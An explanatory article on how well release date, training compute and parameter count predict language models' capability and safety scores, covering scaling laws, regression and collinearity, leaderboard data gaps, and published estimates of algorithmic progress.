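# Forecasting AI safety performance from release date, training compute and model size

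## What is being predicted, and from what?

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write programs and, increasingly, operate software on their own. Developers release new ones every few weeks, faster than anyone can test them thoroughly, so regulators and researchers look for early signs of how a model will do on tests that matter for safety. Two possible signs, both measures of scale, are how much computation the developer used to train the model and how many adjustable numbers it contains. A third is the release date, which is free to look up.

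Suppose a regulator has time to examine only one of two models, and wants to predict which is more dangerous and which is better behaved. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B came out in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and ranked second among the 67 models that the research group Epoch AI then tracked on its capability index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash came out in February 2026 with 35 billion parameters. The regulator would expect Meta's model to be more dangerous based on size, but Alibaba's based on release date. The newer model scores higher on general ability. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page now lists Meta's model at 128 points, 169th out of 248, while its *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page lists Alibaba's at 144 points, in 106th place. But this is only one pair, and the index doesn't measure whether either model would refuse to write malware.

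### Compute, parameters and tokens

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. Training sets their values, and their count, N, is what people usually mean by a model's size. The model reads text in pieces, each a word or part of a word, which researchers call tokens; D stands for the number of tokens it reads in training. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb ties the three together:

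C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from a count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a token passes forward through a network with N parameters, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, another 4N. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure for the middle-sized model in Meta's Llama 3 family, and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B.

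Size is ambiguous for many newer models. In a "mixture of experts" design, the network sends each token through only some of its parameters. Alibaba's 35B-A3B, as its name indicates, has 35 billion parameters in total, with about 3 billion active on any one token. Only the active ones belong in the formula. To spend as much training compute on this model as Meta spent on Llama 3.1-405B, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 2,100 trillion tokens, some 135 times what Meta used. We can safely assume that the newer model got its higher score with far less training compute of its own.

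Interest in these quantities goes back to 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues trained a wide range of models and measured their loss, meaning how badly a model predicts the next token of text. Loss fell along a smooth power law as parameters, data or compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They also concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues corrected this conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but with more than four times as much text, and Chinchilla scored higher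 on a large range of tests. So by 2022 there was good evidence that parameter count alone is a misleading guide to performance. Both sets of laws describe loss, and they don't cover the further steps needed to predict a score on a hacking test, let alone a refusal rate.

### What a release date stands for

A release date causes nothing. A model that sits finished on a server for a year is no better at the end of it. When the date predicts scores, it does so because it moves together with things that do affect them:

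- Algorithms improve. Researchers find network designs and training methods that let a later model do more with the same compute.
- Data gets better and newer. Developers filter out harmful or useless text, remove duplicates and balance topics with increasing care, and a later model has read about more recent events and software.
- Developers can train on the outputs of stronger models, a method known as distillation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of DeepSeek, which used text from its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, reportedly for about $10,000.
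- Developers do more post-training, which is all the training that follows the main run. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use, rather than from model size alone.
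- Safety training changes too. This is the part of post-training in which a developer rewards a model for, say, declining harmful requests. It may do a great deal for a refusal rate and nothing for a mathematics score.
- Models compute more while in use. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page, from a firm that tests models, has this August 2026 model at 10 points on the firm's Intelligence Index with reasoning off and 20 at the highest setting. The parameters, the training compute and the release date are the same in both cases.
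- Training compute itself rises. OpenAI used to raise it about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. The link can break: by Epoch AI's account, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came before it.

Rising compute complicates this list. If later models score higher partly because developers used more compute to train them, some of the effect attributed to release date is due to scale. Because of the other items, a regulator might still learn something from the release date that they couldn't learn from compute.

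How much release date adds to a forecast based on compute seems to depend on the test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models to estimate the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute in the main training run. They fitted the curve on earlier generations and checked it on later ones. On four of six tests, the curve predicted the later models' best scores with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, later models kept exceeding it.

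A newer model may also score higher for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) describes a "recency advantage", in which the developer of a new model can tune it against benchmarks (standard tests) that are already public and against the current leader's scores. The problem may be worse for small models. Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, but cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

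### Dangerous capability and safety behaviour

Safety tests measure either dangerous capabilities or safety behaviour. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Cybench tests this with a set of hacking exercises, and a higher score means more risk. Llama 3.1-405B scored 8%, and the best score on Epoch AI's list is 93%. Safety behaviour is what a model tends to do, for instance when someone asks it to help with a phishing campaign. A typical test gives the model a batch of harmful instructions and records its violation rate, the share that it carries out. A better score on this kind of test is a lower violation rate, which means less risk.

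Compute and release date have a clear connection to the first kind of result. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, so whatever makes models better programmers will tend to make them better attackers, whether or not the developer wants that. Compute and date have no such connection to refusal, which depends heavily on what the developer chose to reward in post-training. Two developers with equal compute in the same month can choose differently. Greater ability could help or hurt, since a stronger model is better at recognising a disguised harmful request and also better at fulfilling one it fails to refuse. The date might still predict refusals if developers as a group are becoming more careful, but that trend would depend on how companies behave, and a company can drop a habit more easily than it can remove a capability its models already have.

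A model's behaviour can also change after release while its size, training compute and release date stay the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to a model's parameters from changes to the system around it: its standing instructions, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the routing that determines which model replies. A new filter, for example, could immediately cut the violation rate.

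Capability is also made up of different skills. By April 2026, two models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, matched the GPT-5 tier on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that they had a different mix of skills. On a test of factual knowledge and of avoiding made-up answers, they scored −42 and −45, against −10 for GPT-5 at its low and medium settings. On tasks where a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 (medium) by 55 to 46. These results would fit the hypothesis that parameters store facts and newer training teaches skills, though two models are weak evidence. If the hypothesis is right, release date should matter more to a regulator worried about automated hacking than to one worried about a model's recall of obscure laboratory details.

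### What leaderboards record, and what they leave out

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from public leaderboards, which rank models by score. Epoch AI's capability index combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Some of the results are Epoch AI's own, some come from other leaderboards, and some, including those for Cybench, come from the developers. If a model has several results on one benchmark under different settings, the index uses the highest. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. AI models grade some of the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists scores next to total and active parameters, price, speed and how much text a model can take in, but it doesn't list training compute.

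Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, to find out whether the rankings are reliable. One concern is that some developers could test several variants in private and disclose only the results they liked. A published score may then be the best of several, which favors developers who test the most variants.

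Test conditions also differ between models and change over time. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows, so even models tested at the same time do not face quite equal conditions. In June 2026 it upgraded three of the tests in its index, removed one and changed the weights, and a fifth version followed later in the year. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reported that score in August, but the same model scores 20 under version 5.0.2. Gemma 4 31B scored 39 in Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) and 4 on the firm's later *Gemma 4 31B* page. Combining the August and December figures would make models appear to be getting rapidly worse. The firm's separate Progress Index avoids this problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each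 model's ability together, so that models can be compared on one scale without all taking the same tests.

It can be unclear which model a score belongs to. Abraham and Bucknall studied nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered version names, but only two publish a central list showing which version a general name currently points to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive models. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale is the one described in the safety documents. This is a problem for a study of release dates because a score measured under a general name may carry the wrong date.

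Training compute is the largest gap in the data. Even for openly released models, which are the easier case, Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026) found that only 2 of 41 entries met a strict standard for reporting the compute of the final training run. Some others gave partial figures, and 37 reported the size of their training data, so compute can still be estimated for many of them with the 6ND formula. In 24 comparisons between a release and its predecessor, disclosure fell in 11 and rose in 6. Researchers end up collecting the numbers themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) used token counts gathered by hand from developers' pages and papers, and left out reasoning models because nobody had recorded how much compute they use when run.

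Developers of closed models publish neither parameter nor token counts, so Epoch AI often estimates these models' training compute from their benchmark scores. It fits a curve of benchmark score against compute for models with known compute, then finds the point on the curve that matches the closed model's score. For models with known compute, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example, the method gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the true figure, which wrongly puts the model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in European law. Epoch AI did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, reasoning that later models need less compute for a given score and the estimate would be too high.

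These compute estimates are reasonable for counting large models, but they can mislead a study of what predicts scores. Compute inferred from a benchmark score will correlate with benchmark scores, which makes compute look like a better predictor than it is. Ordinary errors in the compute figures tend to weaken the correlation. Release dates are less affected by both problems because developers nearly always announce them.

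## How can release date and scale be compared fairly?

Newer models tend to use more training compute, so a plot of scores against release dates mixes the effect of compute with the effects of everything else that improves over time. To separate the two, researchers need to compare the scores of old and new models with equal compute, and of models from the same year with different amounts of compute. Few pairs of models allow these comparisons, so researchers usually use regression, which fits one equation to all the models at once.

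### The basic regression

In a simple form, the equation is:

score = a + b × log10(compute) + c × date + developer effect + error

Software chooses the values that bring the equation as close as possible to the recorded scores. The terms mean the following:

- a is the baseline, the score that the equation gives at a chosen starting compute and date.
- b is the change in score for a tenfold increase in compute, among models with the same date and developer. The logarithm rises by one each time compute rises tenfold, whether from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP or from 10^24 to 10^25.
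- c is the change in score per year, among models with the same compute and developer. It captures whatever improved across the industry apart from compute.
- The developer effect is a constant for each company. It is positive if that company's models score higher than their compute and date would suggest.
- The error is whatever remains for each model, such as an unusual training recipe or luck on the test.

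The ratio c/b converts time into compute. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score (b) and a year adds 5 (c). Then c/b is 0.5, so a year adds as many points as multiplying compute by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. In general, the factor is 10^(c/b). Multiplying a model's training compute by this factor once for every year since a reference date gives its effective compute.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses this conversion on 809 models, but replaces the continuous date in the equation with three periods and the score with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. A straight line fitted to raw scores would eventually predict scores above 100%. Log-odds prevent this by stretching the scale near both ends, so going from 90% to 93% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 60%.

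The ratio c/b can be misleading when the score measures safety behaviour. If compute has almost no effect on refusals, b is close to zero and c/b becomes enormous, which only means that compute is a poor unit for this kind of progress. If more compute made models more compliant with harmful requests while newer training made them less compliant, no increase in compute could match the effect of a release date one year later.

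Using a single ratio also assumes that a year's progress is worth the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found a large exception when it compared transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. An improvement like this has a larger effect as training runs grow, so a steady rise in compute can make it look like steady progress over time. Adding a term that multiplies compute by date can test for this. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* added such terms, and its estimates suggested larger gains from compute in later periods but were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

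### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every model's violation rate follows this rule exactly:

violation rate = 0.90 − 0.05 × (log10(compute) − 23) − 0.10 × years since the start

In a hypothetical example with no developer effects or errors, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP in year 0 carries out 90% of harmful instructions. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers this rate by 5 percentage points and each year lowers it by 10, so c/b is 2 and a year has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute.

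Suppose also that frontier models start at 10^23 FLOP and that their compute grows fivefold a year. The growth rate is realistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

On a log scale, a fivefold increase is 0.699 of a tenfold increase, so the frontier violation rate falls by 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.699 = 0.135 each year. If a researcher has only frontier models, fitting a line to date alone gives a slope of −0.135 a year, and fitting one to compute alone gives −0.135/0.699 = −0.193 per tenfold increase. Both lines fit perfectly, but their slopes are too steep because each includes the effect of the missing predictor.

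Putting both predictors into the equation doesn't separate their effects, because any values of b and c that satisfy 0.699b + c = −0.135 fit the frontier models equally well. The true values, −0.05 and −0.10, are one such pair. Another is +0.05 and −0.17, which would mean that extra compute makes models behave worse. Statisticians call this collinearity. More frontier models wouldn't solve it if they all lay on the same line.

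Two more models might lie off that line. One is new but was trained with only 10^23 FLOP. The other is an old experiment trained with 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the usual amount at the time.

| Invented model | Year | Compute (FLOP) | True violation rate | Forecast from date alone | Forecast from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0 | 10^23 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Frontier | 1 | 5 × 10^23 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
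| Frontier | 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Frontier | 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| New, low compute | 3 | 10^23 | 0.60 | 0.495 | 0.90 |
| Old, high compute | 0 | 10^25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The forecast from date alone makes the new model look safer than it is and the old one more dangerous. The forecast from compute alone errs in the opposite directions. Its errors are larger, but only because the invented rule gives time a strong effect.

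The two extra models also let us recover the true values. The new model has the same compute as the first frontier model but was released three years later, and its violation rate is 0.30 lower, which gives −0.10 a year. The old model has the same release date as the first frontier model but a hundred times the compute, and its violation rate is 0.10 lower, which gives −0.05 per tenfold increase in compute.

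### How close real data come to this problem

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found a pattern close to the invented frontier in real data. Among frontier models, a straight line on either log compute or release date explained more than 91% of the variation in two measures of general capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, also found it hard to separate the contributions of better algorithms and larger training runs in models from 2012 to 2023, because developers had introduced both at the same time.

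Collinearity also makes scaling-law predictions less reliable. When researchers train all their models at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the two quantities rise together, and a fitted equation can't reliably separate their effects. Many different equations then fit the data almost equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,900 small models to compare fixed-ratio designs with more varied ones. The varied designs gave better predictions for held-out models in 97.3% of comparisons. Fixed-ratio data can still determine the combined effect of parameters and tokens, just as the invented frontier determines the total fall of 0.135 a year.

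Leaderboards contain models away from the frontier line, mostly recent ones with low compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses them by taking a model that was once at the frontier and looking for later models with about the same training compute. This holds compute roughly constant without a fitted equation, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of scale. If a small model was distilled from a larger one, its compute total doesn't include the larger model's compute.

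Developers' choices can also bias estimates of c/b. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a company decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its algorithms work in smaller experiments. If companies with the best algorithms also run the largest training runs, a regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to scale, and the estimate of c/b is too low. The estimate is too high if good algorithms let a company use less compute and data.

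Whitfill simulated this with dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and hidden algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much algorithm quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume, but errors of this size would matter for any policy based on c/b. Experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random could fix these errors, but adding more leaderboard entries won't.

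### Why parameters are not compute

Many studies fall back on parameter counts because developers so rarely publish training compute. But the number of training tokens, the other factor in the 6ND formula, has risen quickly. Epoch AI lists three Alibaba models of almost the same size:

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | November 2023 | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
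| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 |

Compute rose sixfold in ten months while size barely changed. Meta also trained its 70-billion-parameter models on much more data, going from 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. A regression on parameter count and release date would treat the models in each set as equal in scale and attribute any improvement to the date.

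This is a general trend among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. At a fixed size, compute therefore grows 3.1-fold a year, or 0.49 of a tenfold step. In the invented example, the yearly effect among models of equal size would be −0.10 − 0.05 × 0.49 = −0.125, instead of the true −0.10. About a fifth of the apparent date effect would be due to compute, and the share would be larger for a test on which compute matters more. A date effect found at fixed size is therefore weaker evidence that release date matters than one found at fixed compute.

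Matching models by training compute is also imperfect, because developers often train a small model on far more text than is efficient so that it will be cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues correct for this by converting each model's compute into the smallest amount that could have reached the same predicted loss.

### The statistical tools

The simplest tool is rank correlation. Researchers rank the models by date and by violation rate, then measure how well the two rankings agree. Spearman's version runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. It doesn't require a straight-line relationship, and one extreme model can't dominate the result. However, it compares only two quantities and holds nothing else constant. For the six invented models, violation rate has a rank correlation of −0.97 with date and −0.38 with compute, though both affect the rate.

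Regression coefficients for release date and size are hard to compare because one is measured per year and the other per tenfold increase in size. Standardised coefficients put the predictors on a common scale by giving the change in score for a one standard deviation increase in each. The standard deviation measures how widely the models in the sample differ, so the result depends on which models the researchers chose. Under the invented rule, both standardised coefficients would be −0.05 in a sample with standard deviations of one tenfold step in size and half a year in release date. If the dates were twice as spread out, date would look twice as important, even though the rule hadn't changed.

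A mixed-effects model is a regression that accounts for groups, such as AI models from the same developer or family (a named series like Llama or Qwen). Each group gets its own baseline, and the method treats these baselines as draws from a common distribution. When a group has only a few models, the method pulls its baseline towards the average, so that two lucky results don't make a developer look exceptional. It also estimates how much the baselines vary, which indicates how much the developer matters after accounting for size and date. The alternative is to use fixed effects, which are separate constants estimated for each group without pulling them towards the average.

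Shapley shares divide up R², the share of the variation in scores that a regression explains. If date and compute overlap, whichever enters the regression first gets credit for the overlap, so the Shapley method averages each predictor's contribution over every possible order. Among the invented frontier models, either predictor explains everything when it comes first and adds nothing when it comes second, so each gets 50%, even though compute accounts for only about 26% of the yearly fall. With all six invented models, the shares become 88% for date and 12% for compute. Shapley shares divide credit fairly within one sample, but they can change a lot from one sample to another.

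All these tools describe models that the researchers have already seen. A stricter check is to fit the equation without some models and then predict their scores. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their equation by leaving out one model at a time. Pimpale and colleagues sorted models by release date, fitted their equations to the earliest quarter and tested them on the next, then repeated this with a growing set of past models. Pimpale's method is closer to a regulator's problem because it never uses later models to predict earlier ones.

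### Undisclosed sizes, few families and shared bases

Closed models are excluded from analyses of parameter count because their sizes are usually undisclosed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) could use all 72 of its models to study release date, but only the 46 open-weight ones to study size. A correlation with date across all the models isn't comparable to a correlation with size across the open-weight ones, because the samples differ as well as the predictors.

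Some researchers use outside estimates to fill in missing compute figures. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* did this for 16 models, then repeated the analysis without them and found the same broad patterns. This check is sensible because errors in the compute figures can weaken the estimated effect of compute, so that part of it is wrongly attributed to release date.

Mixed-effects models can misestimate the variation between families when there are few of them. In simulations, *Fixed or random?* found that estimates of the variation between groups are biased towards zero when there are fewer than five groups. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* also found that these estimates can be biased, but that slopes such as b and c were estimated fairly well. Nakao and Takemoto had four families and estimated the variation between them at zero, which they called suggestive rather than conclusive.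 Their size and date coefficients are therefore more reliable than any inference that the developer doesn't matter.

Public leaderboards look like larger datasets than they are because many of their models are fine-tunes, which are existing base models given further training. In the data behind *Is there "Secret Sauce"*, 770 leaderboard entries come from 211 base models. Entries with the same base share most of their training compute and often their strengths and weaknesses, so treating them as independent makes the results look too certain. Tests on left-out models also become too easy if another model with the same base stays in the data.

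Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving out whole model families at a time or by limiting how many related models they include. Ho and colleagues used at most three models from each paper. Release dates can also be misleading, because a fine-tune released in 2025 may be built on a base model from 2023, which received most of the training.

### Explaining past scores and forecasting new ones

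Researchers need the separate values of b and c to explain past scores. For instance, a government considering a cap on training compute would want to know how violation rates would change if compute stopped growing and everything else continued. The combined trend may be enough to forecast the next frontier model. In the invented example, the forecasts from date alone and from compute alone are both 0.36 for year 4, and both are right as long as compute keeps growing fivefold.

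If compute stopped growing after year 3, the true rate in year 4 would be 0.395. The forecast from date alone would still be 0.36, and the forecast from compute alone would stay at 0.495. Only the full equation would give 0.395, and no one could have estimated that equation from frontier data alone.

The best predictor can also depend on which models a regulator cares about. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests on later models, compute gave smaller errors than release date across all models, but the best method for forecasting the frontier started from release date. This makes sense if frontier developers increase compute and improve their methods at a steady pace, since the date then tracks both. Away from the frontier, models released in the same month can differ a thousandfold in compute, so a regulator can't infer a model's compute from its release date.

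## How much less compute does the same capability need each year?

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given score with less training compute. The main estimates are that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 each year. Anson Ho, who worked on two of these estimates, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Researchers usually call this decline algorithmic progress, although Ho suspects that much of it comes from better data.

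A model's effective compute depends on how quickly the compute needed for the same capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP today achieves as much as 9 × 10^24 FLOP did two years ago. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute at the frontier grows about 11-fold a year, by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. With Ho's guess of 10 for algorithms, growth would be about 37-fold, so a forecast depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress it uses.

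### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues started from the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to loss, and added the date:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y0))

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Most versions of the equation left it out, since the data couldn't pin it down.
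- A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. The exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B / D^β does the same for training data.
- Y is the publication date and Y0 a reference year. The two exponential terms reduce the loss as years pass, even if N and D stay the same, and p and q set how fast.

Reducing the parameter term in this way has the same effect as giving the model more parameters. The number of effective parameters doubles every (α/p) × ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every (β/q) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

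The study's central estimate was that the compute needed for the same capability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, which people usually round to 3. The researchers compared 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Epoch AI says updated data later widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

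Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so better methods would account for a little over four of the ten orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. But Ho and colleagues observed no gain close to that size between actual models, and they warned against assuming that very small models could now match much larger ones. Their equation also can't separate better algorithms from better data, and it leaves out post-training.

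Like the single ratio c/b, the equation assumes that a year's progress cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The researchers also tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, which would make progress depend on scale. Those versions predicted left-out models almost as well, so the data couldn't rule out that dependence.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

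Benchmarks test skills such as programming more directly than loss does, but models master most of them within a few years, so no single benchmark covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together:

expected score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and s sets how steeply scores rise around that point. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's capability index was developed from this method, with the numbers rescaled. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty ranges.

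To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + m

The slope k is the benefit of more compute, and m is the quality of a model's methods. The estimates of k come from comparing models within three Meta families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Meta trained each family with the same methods at several sizes, so this is a sensible way to address the collinearity problem. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, m rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

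The main weakness is k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The compute needed falls fourfold a year if k is estimated from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold if it is estimated from Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range is 1 to 50. When k is small, extra compute seems to help little, so more of the observed improvement is attributed to methods. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

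Another version of the calculation used the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable overall. It gave a ninefold fall, with a range of 3 to 40.

### Finding the cheapest model at each level

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He chose a score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and found the first model to reach it. He then looked for later models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through these record-holders. The slope gives the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach that score. Scher repeated this for a series of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025.

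The median slope was a 16-fold fall in required compute per year, which is a halving about every three months. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, gave about 60-fold. His forecast for the following year, which also took other research into account, was a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

This approach needs few assumptions about how compute and capability relate, but each line is based on only a handful of models. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho notes that one of Scher's capability levels gave a fall in required compute of about 30,000-fold a year. Ho also compares two models to show how such a figure can be meaningless. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would be a 244-million-fold fall in a year. That is implausibly fast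 for improvements in methods, and it is more likely that one company used its compute less efficiently than the other.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on fixed texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models at each date | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the best methods at each date | 9× | 3× to 40× |
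| MIRI, median | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× | Not given |
| MIRI, weighted average | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | about 60× | Not given |

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed no estimate of the yearly rate newer than those in Ho's February review.

In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a related measure, the densing law, which tracks parameters instead of compute. They define a model's density as the number of parameters that a reference model would need for the same score, divided by the number the model actually has. A 7-billion-parameter model that matches a 14-billion-parameter reference has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three months. This trend helps predict what will soon run on a laptop, but it isn't a rate of algorithmic progress in the usual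 sense, because open models have been trained on more and more tokens per parameter, so some of the gain in density comes from extra compute.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much more capability better methods would get from the largest training runs. Scher measured catch-up progress, which can be observed directly in later models. Estimating frontier progress requires a guess about something that never happened, such as what OpenAI could have built in 2020 with the compute it has now.

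Catching up is probably easier. A company that follows another knows the goal is achievable and can often train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the training compute, not counting the teacher's. But distillation can't take a developer past the best existing model in the same way, because there is no stronger model to copy. *Rosetta Stone* left distilled models out of its main estimate where it could identify them, while Scher included them.

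The relevant rate depends on what a regulator wants to know. A regulator worried that a small company will reproduce a model already known to be dangerous needs the catch-up rate. That rate also determines how quickly compute thresholds in law lose their effect, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering them. For a regulator worried about what the next very large model will be able to do, the catch-up rate could be far too high.

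The estimate also depends on the choice of test. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which post-training isn't meant to improve. Recent benchmarks reward reasoning and tool use, which post-training has improved a great deal. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on difficult science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved, though they also use more compute per answer.

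Missing compute figures affect some methods more than others. Scher's record-holders are chosen for having the lowest recorded compute, so a single model whose compute is underestimated can set the trend. Closed models are often missing from the data, so the first model known to have reached a score may have used an unusually large amount of compute to get there. Few developers publish their post-training compute, so estimates based on recent models may include the gains from post-training but not all of the compute it used.

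Comparing two models trained with similar compute avoids several of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From results like this, Epoch AI estimates that compute efficiency improves two- to fivefold each year. This is only one case, but it makes the lower half of the published range look more plausible for ordinary pre-training (the main training run, before post-training).

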